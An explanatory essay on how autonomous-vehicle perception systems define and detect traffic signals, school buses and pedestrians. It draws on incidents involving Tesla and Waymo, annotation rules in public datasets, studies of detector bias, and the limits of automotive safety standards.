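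A label that gives only a traffic light's state can be accurate without showing whether the car must stop, because a red light for the bus lane and a red light for the car's own lane get the same label. The image alone can't always show whether a light is relevant. A left-turn arrow is relevant only if the car is turning left, but the image at the moment of decision may be the same if the car is going straight on. The network therefore also needs the planned route.

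Many developers supply the missing information with a map. They drive the streets and record the position of every signal and the lanes it governs. While driving, the car estimates its position and computes where each mapped signal should appear in the image. The detector then classifies the signal's state from that part of the image, and the car uses the map to apply that state to the right lanes.

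The match depends on how well the car knows where it is. In a simple camera model, an object at distance Z and sideways offset X appears

u = f · X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and two signals for neighbouring lanes hang 3.5 metres apart. At 60 metres they are 58 pixels apart in the image. If the car misjudges its heading by one degree, both expected positions shift by about 17 pixels, which still leaves little doubt about which is which. At 200 metres, however, the signals are only about 17 pixels apart, so the same error can give one lane's signal to the other.

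A map also lets the software ignore a red shop sign and shows where to expect a signal, even if the signal is unlit. But maps go out of date, and somebody has to plan for temporary roadwork signals that no map contains.

### The moon and the lorry

In July 2021 Jordan Nelson, a Tesla owner, posted a video of a drive with the car's driver-assistance system on. A low, yellow moon was over the road, and the car's display repeatedly showed a yellow traffic light. Nelson wrote that the car kept wanting to slow down.

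The system got the colour roughly right but mistook the moon for a traffic light. Nobody intends a traffic-light detector to include the moon, and annotation rules would be unlikely to list it as a signal, so this looks like an implementation gap. The network probably learned a shortcut, since a bright yellow disc above a road is nearly always a signal in street images. The video cannot confirm this because it shows only the display, not what the network computed.

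A traffic light rises in the image as the car approaches it, while the moon stays at the same height. In the same camera model, a lamp five metres above the camera appears 50 pixels above the centre of the image from 100 metres away and 100 pixels above it from 50 metres. Software that compared frames over a few seconds, or checked a map of signals, could have rejected the moon as a signal.

A month earlier, another owner's video had shown a Tesla following a lorry loaded with unlit traffic signals. The display drew one traffic light after another, as if the car were driving past them. A labeller told to draw a box round every traffic signal would have been right to mark these, even though they weren't installed at a junction. The fault may therefore lie in the specification, if Tesla's rules never dealt with signals in transit, or in later software that treated every detected signal as part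 of the road. Both videos became popular because the errors were so odd, and neither shows how often such errors occur.

### Tesla cars and red lights

Missing a red light is more dangerous than detecting a yellow light that isn't there. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Tesla cars using "Full Self-Driving", which requires a driver's supervision. Fifty-eight incident reports prompted the inquiry, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The reports covered red-light violations and others, such as driving in the wrong lane.

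In its opening summary, NHTSA counted six crashes in which a car entered a junction on red. It also had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stop fully or stay stopped, or that showed the wrong signal state on the display.

These complaints suggest different faults. A wrong state on the display suggests a perception error. A car that stops for a red light and then sets off has presumably recognised the light at some point. It may then have applied another lane's green light to its own lane, which is an error about relevance, or its planning software may have moved the car off despite a correct reading. NHTSA also learned of repeated violations at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla then took action. Random misses are a less likely explanation for repeated violations at one place, which suggest a problem with the layout or the stored road data but don't show which.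 Because the complaints are drivers' allegations, the inquiry's opening is poor evidence of how many violations were perception failures, though it is good evidence that red-light violations occurred.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the city went dark. Driverless Waymo cars stopped in the road, some in junctions.

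When a traffic signal goes dark, drivers have to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. Software that looks only for lit lamps would not distinguish a dark signal from no signal and might drive through without stopping.

Waymo's cars did not generally fail in this way. The company designs them to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post on the outage, as quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless taxis, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In some cases, the software asks a remote employee to confirm that the car may proceed through a dark signal. These requests spiked during the outage, and the resulting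 backlog delayed the answers.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, but a queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than employees can answer them. On an ordinary day, a few dark signals cause no queue, so tests at single junctions would not expose the problem.

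*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, an average of about two for each car in the area. Some stoppages may not have involved a car waiting for an answer, since Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others.

The stalled cars also got in the way of emergency services. A Waymo representative told the commission that this happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cited three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and warned that the city's records were not comprehensive. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a later city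 hearing and acknowledged that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, called the episode an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune (2025). The evidence mostly supports him. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) blames the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights, but the company had chosen to make some crossings depend on a human answer and had decided how many people would be available to give it. Waymo is the only source for the 7,000 crossings, and uncertainty in perception may have triggered some requests. But the cars stopped mostly because of a confirmation rule that did not scale, so the stoppages should not be counted as perception errors.

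### When a school bus becomes a signal

An American school bus has flashing red lamps and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. Many have a crossing arm at the front, which keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of questions to Waymo, the regulator NHTSA counts signs and signals mounted on buses as traffic control devices, like a traffic light on a pole.

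School-bus signals move with the bus, so no map can list where they will be. Drivers must stop for a bus that is loading children with its lamps flashing, but not for the same bus when it is parked with its lamps off. They must also remain stopped until the signals end, so a system has to keep checking the signals after it first recognises the bus.

A single frame can also show a flashing lamp as unlit, because the lamps go on and off about once or twice a second. The software has to combine frames over a second or so to tell a flashing lamp from one that is switched off, and it has to keep treating the bus as active during the dark intervals.

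Whether a driver must stop for a school bus also depends on the road layout. Texas requires traffic in both directions to stop on an ordinary road, but exempts drivers separated from the bus's side by a barrier or similar division. States can also differ on what counts as a divided road. In 2018, Georgia exempted oncoming drivers on roads divided by a turn lane, then withdrew the exemption in 2019. The rule for those drivers changed twice in about a year, although a camera would have recorded the same scene each time.

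### Atlanta and the recall

Waymo had trouble with school buses in two cities. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm and crossing arm were out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, past the crossing arm and near children who were getting off, and continued down the bus's left side past the stop arm. NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, and it considered earlier incidents of the same kind very likely.

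Waymo told TechInformed that the bus was partly blocking a driveway from which the car was emerging, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car. If so, the sensors could not detect these signals at the start, and a better definition of a stopped school bus would not have helped. But the car later passed the extended stop arm on the other side, so poor visibility can explain why it set off but is a weaker explanation for the whole manoeuvre.

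In December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo gave a different explanation for a group of incidents. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new software, a car could stop or slow for a school bus, then calculate that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way while the school bus's lamps were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

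On this account, the cars had recognized the school bus and were already yielding to it, so these incidents should not count as a gap in the concept of a school bus. The fault lay in a wrong prediction about what the bus would do next, described as a judgement that the car was "impeding the bus", and in the rule that acted on it. The rule should have kept the car stationary even if the prediction had been right. Waymo changed the priorities so that avoiding obstruction no longer outranks staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

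Waymo identified the behaviour in October, decided on 30 October to issue an urgent fix, and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. Because the cars already had the fix, none were taken off the road for the recall. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

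The recall explains only some of the reported cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six incidents there since May, and videos show cars crossing a double yellow line in at least three of them. Any incident before the August software cannot have had the cause that Waymo described. All six may have happened later, since Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* dates the start of the Atlanta trouble to September, and "since May" may only mark when the school district began counting. Even if so, Austin reported another 19 incidents, and Waymo's 12 citations cover at most part of the combined total.

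### Austin and the remote answer

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Five of the 19 incidents occurred after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. In mid-January, two months after the update was complete, School Transportation News put the Austin total at 24. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's total had risen to nine.

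The best evidence about a failure after the fix comes from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped on an undivided road to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

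The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. No crash occurred.

The question shows that the software had not determined whether the bus's signals were active, despite clear weather and daylight. This uncertainty is a weakness in perception, but it did not by itself cause the violation, because the car had stopped, which is the right response to doubt. The human agent then answered incorrectly, and the driving software relied on that answer although the stop arms were still extended. The agent's check could have been better than the software's, but it removed a correct precaution. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer.

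Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one behind it. They may have misread the situation or ignored it. Their behaviour gives some idea of what happens on that street, but it does not change the intended concept, because they had the same legal duty as the Waymo car.

Waymo appears to have treated recognizing the lamps as part of the problem. In a statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, it described collecting data with the school district on different light patterns and conditions, which would be of little use if the only fault were a rule about obstructing buses. The company also claimed "material improvement" since its software update. Koopman objected that improvement is easier from a poor starting point, and that incidents were still occurring.

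Talk1370 reported that another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus that was loading children on 25 March 2026, and that the NTSB added the incident to its investigation. Later in 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

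NHTSA is trying to find, among other things, what caused the incidents after the remedy, according to a quotation in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause either. Video from the bus cannot identify the cause, because a missed lamp, a bad driving rule and a wrong answer from a remote agent all look the same from outside. In December 2025, NHTSA therefore asked Waymo for its records of each incident, including the paths the car planned, the movements it predicted for other road users, and video of any remote assistance.

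## What counts as a pedestrian

Pedestrians, unlike traffic lights, have no design standards that limit how they may look. At this third level of abstraction, whoever writes the annotation rules therefore has to guess which borderline cases people would ordinarily call pedestrians.

### From "on foot" to "human"

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, starts with a dictionary definition. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users, so engineers who want to include them might write "person" instead. The dictionary defines "person" as "human", which is no easier to apply to an image. Each definition replaces one word with another that is supposed to be more basic, and the process never settles on a final definition.

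According to the white paper, every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. But it causes more trouble in machine learning because engineers use the technique where the words of the specification are furthest from the data. For example, the specification uses the word "human", while the data is a grid of pixel values.

Defining a pedestrian as someone "on foot" is fairly clear, but it excludes people whom the makers want to include, which a reader can notice without looking at any images. Defining a pedestrian as a "person" includes everyone it should, but leaves unclear how to label a driver behind a windscreen or a face on a poster. Nobody notices this gap until someone encounters such a case.

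Because a written definition cannot fully specify what counts as a pedestrian, Delseny and colleagues conclude that engineers must treat the training data as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency as a written requirement. On this view, a labeller who forgets to draw a box around a pedestrian has introduced an error into the specification.

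Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition avoids the phrase "on foot" but still doesn't settle whether a person in a wheelchair counts. It also leaves out a child on the kerb who is about to step off it, although a careful driver would already be watching that child.

California's Vehicle Code has a more exact definition, which counts as a pedestrian anyone who is on foot or using a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle. It also includes people on certain electric mobility devices, and people who use a self-propelled wheelchair or motorised tricycle because a physical disability prevents them from getting about otherwise. Someone on a kick scooter is therefore a pedestrian, while someone on an electric scooter of nearly the same shape generally isn't. Even a perfectly trained detector could not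 follow this definition exactly, because a camera can't record whether someone on a motorised tricycle needs it because of a disability.

### Five sets of annotation rules

Carmakers rarely publish their annotation rules, but the makers of public datasets publish at least part of theirs. The table compares the rules for five public datasets, based on their papers and labelling documents. CityPersons and KITTI contain street scenes recorded mostly in Germany, nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore, and the Waymo Open Dataset was recorded by Waymo's cars in American cities. COCO is a general collection of everyday photographs that developers often use for a detector's first round of training. "Unclear" means that the main documentation doesn't settle the case.

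| | CityPersons | KITTI | COCO | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | rider | cyclist | person, with a separate bicycle | part of the bicycle's box | cyclist |
| Person on a scooter | rider | unclear | person | "personal mobility" | pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user | rider | unclear | person | "wheelchair" | presumably pedestrian |
| Person sitting on a bench | sitting person | sitting person | person | pedestrian, marked as sitting | presumably pedestrian |
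| Mannequin | region to ignore | unclear | unclear | adult pedestrian | no label |
| Poster or reflection | region to ignore | unclear | unclear | unclear | no label |
| Person mostly hidden | box for the estimated whole body and another for the visible part | box with a grade of occlusion | outline of the visible part | box if at least one laser or radar return hits the person | in camera images, box round the visible part |

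CityPersons adds bounding boxes to an older dataset, Cityscapes, whose labellers separated persons from riders by imagining the human moving one metre. If the human would walk that metre, the label is "person", and if the human would use a device, the label is "rider". The test is easy to apply, and it correctly classes someone pushing a bicycle as a person. The woman killed by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was pushing one. The test also puts wheelchair users in the same class as motorcyclists, which is rarely useful in a car, because a wheelchair moves at about walking pace and often uses the pavement.

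A network trained on nuScenes learns to count mannequins as pedestrians, while one trained on Waymo's data learns to reject them. CityPersons leaves them out of training. The nuScenes rule has a practical advantage, even though it looks odd, since a mannequin and a person standing still can look the same in an image.

Dividing people into different classes is dangerous only when it leaves someone out of all of them. A car that brakes for both pedestrians and riders will brake for a wheelchair user classified as either, although it may predict that person's movements badly. In nuScenes, the labellers gave wheelchairs and scooters their own categories, but the standard detection benchmark discards both when it merges the 23 original categories into ten. Its scoring program then has no box for a person in a wheelchair, so it counts a pedestrian detection there as a false positive.

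### One street, two correct answers

Suppose a camera photographs a woman walking, a teenager on an electric scooter and a mannequin outside a clothes shop.

| In the image | Waymo Open | nuScenes benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Woman walking | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Teenager on a scooter | pedestrian | discarded |
| Mannequin | no label | pedestrian |

Careful labellers would find two pedestrians under either set of rules, but only the woman counts as one under both. If a detector learned Waymo's rules perfectly and an engineer scored it on the nuScenes benchmark, it would get one correct detection, one false positive (the teenager) and one miss (the mannequin), so its precision and recall would both be 50%. The engineer might conclude that the detector had failed to generalise to a new city, even though the data and the learning were both sound. Anyone who moves a detector between datasets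 therefore has to reconcile their labelling rules before interpreting the score.

It is worse for a car to fail to detect the teenager than to brake for the mannequin. A team that uses the original nuScenes labels can restore the teenager by merging the categories differently, but it first has to notice that the benchmark removed the teenager.

### How far labellers agree

Published figures on whether labellers agree about who is a pedestrian at all are scarce. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, measured agreement on something easier. They had two people label the age and gender of pedestrians in four sets of street images, then compared the answers using Cohen's kappa:

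κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from 0.80 to 0.87 for gender and from 0.83 to 0.93 for age, which is "substantial" to "almost perfect" on the usual scale.

High agreement overall can still leave a lot of doubt about a rare group. In CityPersons, κ for age was 0.847, and the final labels contain 233 children among 4,801 people, or about 5%. If both labellers called about that share children, they would agree on 90.8% of people by chance. A κ of 0.847 then corresponds to agreement on 98.6% of people and disagreement on about 68, which is a lot beside 233 children. (An arbitrator helped the two labellers settle such cases.)

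The images were also fairly easy to label. Li and colleagues kept only people whom the datasets already counted as pedestrians, who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. This removed most of the cases that would test a definition of "pedestrian", such as wheelchair users, scooter riders and half-hidden people, before anyone measured agreement.

Labels on older benchmarks were often poor for more ordinary reasons. In *How Far Are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), Zhang, Benenson and colleagues relabelled the Caltech pedestrian dataset, correcting misaligned boxes and adding people the first labellers had missed. Detectors improved even when only a small part of their training data had the cleaner labels.

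Interviews suggest that carmakers have trouble writing rules. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed practitioners in the Swedish car industry about how they specify data and annotations. The interviewees lacked good measures of data quality and clear definitions of annotation quality. The work is also divided among carmakers, software suppliers and annotation firms, and the interviewees said problems in those business relationships were another obstacle. A labeller with a question about wheelchairs may therefore have to go through two or three companies to reach somebody who can say what the car is for. The interviews can't show how often such questions go unanswered, and the carmakers' rules remain private.

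### Children

Every dataset in the table includes children among the people it labels, so the written rules give detectors no reason to miss them more often than adults. They do anyway. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors, all from before 2025, on 19,524 adults and 591 children. A few of the results show the range:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
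| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

The average gap is 20 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The best detectors are the most uneven in relative terms, because they have improved more at finding adults than at finding children. Cascade RCNN missed children about five times as often as adults, while PRNet, which missed nearly half of the adults, missed children only 1.4 times as often.

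*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found the same bias in an earlier generation of detectors, with all 24 of the top-performing methods missing children more often than adults. It offers two explanations. Children are rare in street images, partly because they are a minority of the population (18% of people in France were under 15) and partly because they are often in school when the recording cars drive past. They are also harder to detect because they are smaller and more likely to run, play and bend down.

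Li and colleagues favour size as the explanation for why detectors miss children more often than adults. They show that the bounding boxes of children and of missed pedestrians both tend to be small. This fits their explanation, but a stronger test would compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. If the difference disappeared, a sharper camera would help; otherwise, the developers would need more images of children. It is not yet known how much of the gap comes from the data and how much from the learning.

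The rules for testing also affect who counts as a pedestrian, although nobody wrote them with children in mind. Li and colleagues follow common practice in leaving out pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall. In the camera model used for traffic lights, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult of 1.75 metres reaches the 50-pixel limit at 35 metres and a child of 1.10 metres at 22 metres. Between those distances, the test includes the adult and leaves out the child standing beside them, so a carmaker can't use it to check whether its system detects children at 30 metres.

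### Darkness and skin tone

Darkness has about as large an effect as age. Li and colleagues found that the average miss rate for adults doubled from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night, while the rate for children rose from 41.3% to 63.2%. The percentages imply that only 71 of the children appeared at night, so the increase for children is less certain. Miss rates for men and women were almost equal by day (17.2% and 17.3%) but rose to 33.2% for men and 36.6% for women at night, when the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The groups may have differed in clothing or in where they walked, but the study doesn't establish the cause, and no annotation rule accounts for the difference.

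The evidence on skin tone is mixed. On average, the same eight detectors missed 30.2% of people with light skin and 29.7% of people with dark skin, which is not a significant difference. Three of the detectors did show a significant difference, and each missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. These comparisons rest on 3,513 people from a single American dataset, 789 of them with dark skin.

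By contrast, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that a detector called DETR detected lighter-skinned people more readily and with more confidence. The test used FACET, a set of photographs whose labels include the person's apparent skin tone. DETR did worse for everyone as the researchers darkened the images. Because the photographs contained fewer people with darker skin, the researchers repeated the test with 1,000 randomly chosen images for each skin tone. DETR still did better for lighter-skinned people on a measure of how many people it found, but a second measure no longer showed a significant difference.

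Testing on equal numbers of people from each group makes the comparison fairer, but the detector may still have learned from unequal numbers. So we can't tell from the results whether a difference in detection comes from the training data or from how the detector learns. Dark skin also reflects less light to the camera, which could contribute to the difference in low-light images. Both studies tested older detectors, so neither is a good guide to the detectors in current cars. In the first study, any effect of skin tone was much smaller than the effects of age and low light.

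### Posture and hidden legs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study with far more people, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Three were versions of YOLOv12, released that year, and five were older designs built to detect pedestrians. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, such as knees and wrists, and a program used these points to work out each person's posture.

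The detectors tended to miss people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side. Missing people seen from the side matters most for safety, because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The researchers repeated the evaluation for people at least 110 pixels tall to check that small, distant figures weren't causing these results.

Rarity can explain some of this, since only 39% of the pedestrians had their legs together and only 31% stood side-on. But 75% had straight arms, so at least in this dataset the detectors did worse on the more common arm position. If their training data had similar proportions, which seems likely, adding more images of straight-armed people might not help. Perhaps a bent elbow gives a more distinctive outline, in which case the gap comes from the features the networks learned to use.

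Hiding the lower body impaired detection more than hiding the upper body or the head. For ALFNet, one of the older detectors, a hidden ankle was associated with a miss rate about 30 points higher, and a hidden nose with one about 4 points higher. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because a parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides much of the legs as well, whereas a nose is hidden whenever a person faces away. Still, the weakness matters because pedestrians often step out from between parked cars.

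The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold, which engineers choose after training. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system ignores any that score below the threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75, ALFNet's miss rate rose from 7% to 61%, and Cascade R-CNN's from 1.2% to 10.8%. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more people but also produces more false alarms. The system's concept of a pedestrian therefore changes with the threshold, even though the network stays the same, and miss rates can be compared only if they were measured at comparable thresholds.

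Cascade R-CNN, a design from 2018, had the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, ahead of all three versions of YOLOv12. Its developers had trained it on several large and varied datasets before specialising it for pedestrians, which suggests that varied data can matter more than a newer architecture. The evaluation used both the dataset's training and validation images, so any detector already trained on them would have had an advantage.

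### People using mobility aids

Comparable miss rates for wheelchair users are hard to find because measuring them requires labels. Even nuScenes, which has a wheelchair category, contains only about 500 wheelchair boxes, compared with about 208,000 for adult pedestrians, and the same wheelchair appears in many successive frames.

Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, made a dataset to fill the gap. They mounted a camera on a four-metre pole above a car park in Montreal and filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, then labelled more than 28,000 images with nine categories. When one person pushes another in a wheelchair, the labellers draw three boxes, one for the pair and one for each person. Someone pushing an empty wheelchair has a separate category. (Liu and colleagues list nuScenes among the datasets that don't distinguish people with mobility aids. This is wrong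 about its labels, though right about its detection benchmark.)

They trained seven detectors on these images and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes. YOLOX scored highest at 49.5, Faster R-CNN scored 49.4, and DINO scored lowest at 27.8. When the scoring allowed more loosely placed boxes, the highest score was 73.9.

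These scores mostly reflect how hard it is to draw accurate boxes and also tell nine similar categories apart. A detector loses points if it finds a man pushing an empty wheelchair but labels him an ordinary pedestrian, even though a car would brake for him either way. The scores therefore don't mean that the detectors missed half of the wheelchair users. To calculate a miss rate, one would have to merge the categories and count the people with no box.

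The volunteers were also graduate students, none of whom used a mobility aid in daily life. Students can imitate the look of a wheelchair user, but they may not move like people who have used a wheelchair for years. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design in Toronto, has described testing several driving models with a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. Every model's decision was to drive on, which would have hit her. After the developers added more data about wheelchairs, the models produced the same decision with greater confidence. Treviranus supposes that they had learned how wheelchairs usually move. This is an anecdote about research models, with no published figures, but it shows how extra data can strengthen a shortcut if it consists of typical cases.

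### Reflective clothing

All the scores so far come from detectors run on recorded images. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, tested finished cars. They wanted to know whether clothing that helps drivers see pedestrians also improves automatic braking.

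The researchers used a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all from 2023. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult-sized dummy crossed from one side or the other. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket over black clothing, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The light at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux; the US government recommends 20. The two directions, four outfits and three light levels made 24 conditions with low beams. Two more conditions used high beams and black clothing. The researchers ran each condition up to three times per car and stopped early if the results were consistent.

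The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in 2% of 53 (one run). These rates combine all the clothing and lighting conditions, so they are of little use for judging the effect of reflective material. The average speed reductions in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) are more useful. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

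| Car and lighting (low beams) | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, 0 lux | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The Subaru averaged 100% in every condition except reflective strips at 10 lux, where it averaged 82%.

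With low beams on an unlit road, the Honda didn't slow for any outfit, so that row can't show an effect of clothing. The effect is clear at 20 lux, where both the Honda and the Mazda slowed for black clothing but not for the same clothing with strips. The jacket stopped the Honda from reacting but helped the Mazda at two of the three light levels.

People easily recognise the strips as a person because they move like a walking body. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the two cars may have detected separate segments instead of the whole person a driver would see. This is plausible because reflective material sends light back towards its source, and a car's camera sits fairly close to its headlights, so the strips look very bright and the black cloth between them very dark. But the manufacturers' software is closed, and the test can't confirm the explanation.

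The makers surely intend these systems to brake for road workers, and it is hard to imagine an annotation rule that excludes people in reflective clothing. The fault is in the data if hardly anyone in the training images wore such clothing, and otherwise in the learning. The Subaru's results show that the task was possible with the equipment of the time.

The official tests are also part of the problem. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V earned "advanced", one grade below the top, in an earlier round of night ratings. Kidd and Spivey warn that strict requirements for dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy. Czarnecki and Salay say a specification of "pedestrian" should cover clothing, among other things, but the standard test covers only one outfit. This part of the gap is in the specification, and adding outfits to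 the test would narrow it. Requiring a system to detect a person even after a change of clothes would be a partial specification, because it wouldn't define "person".

The strips in the IIHS test were on black cloth, whereas road workers normally wear them on bright fluorescent clothing. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American motoring club, tested real work clothing on four newer cars, with five runs for each car and outfit at 40 km/h. At night the results were:

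| Car | Avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing | Avoided it in work clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Work clothing did no harm overall. The cars avoided 13 of 20 collisions when the pedestrian wore it and 12 of 20 when the pedestrian wore ordinary clothing. Only the Accord did worse with work clothing. It braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothing, though once too late, but neither warned nor braked in the five runs with work clothing. In AAA's 2019 test, earlier versions of the same four models avoided no collisions at night.

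Five runs is a small sample. If clothing made no difference and the Accord happened to brake in three runs out of ten, all three would fall among the five with ordinary clothing about one time in twelve. The result is more convincing alongside the CR-V's, since both cars come from the same manufacturer and both failed with reflective clothing. By day, the Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs, whatever the dummy wore. Work clothing alone therefore doesn't stop Honda's system from recognizing a pedestrian. The problem seems to require darkness and headlights too, so engineers who checked only daytime images of road workers would not find it.

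## Writing a specification that a pedestrian detector can be checked against

Car makers normally check safety-critical software against a written specification. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, assumes that this specification is complete. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examine how that assumption applies to trained networks. They credit an earlier paper by Spanfelner and colleagues with pointing out that a car that moves among people has to perceive human categories such as "pedestrian", which may be impossible to specify completely.

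Under the standard, developers start from a safety goal, such as not hitting pedestrians, and refine it step by step into requirements for each piece of software. They verify each step against the one before, then test the software against its requirements. This process fails for the component that determines what counts as a pedestrian.

Delseny and colleagues want engineers to treat the training data as part of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki agree that the data needs written requirements, but they don't accept a training set as a substitute for a specification. Unlike a training set, which covers only its own images, a specification can constrain inputs that nobody has recorded.

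### How much of the standard still applies

The part of ISO 26262 on software recommends 83 methods, many of them for verification (such as inspecting a design) or testing. Salay and Czarnecki asked which of these would still work if the software had no specification, and which would still work if it had one but engineers couldn't interpret its internals. They scored the verification and testing methods separately, for each of the standard's four risk grades:

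S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over the methods m of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at risk grade a, and 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose there were three methods with weights 2, 2 and 1, and only the first and last still worked. The score would be 3/5, or 0.60. The published figures are averages over the four grades:

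| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but interpretable software | 0.50 | 0.52 |
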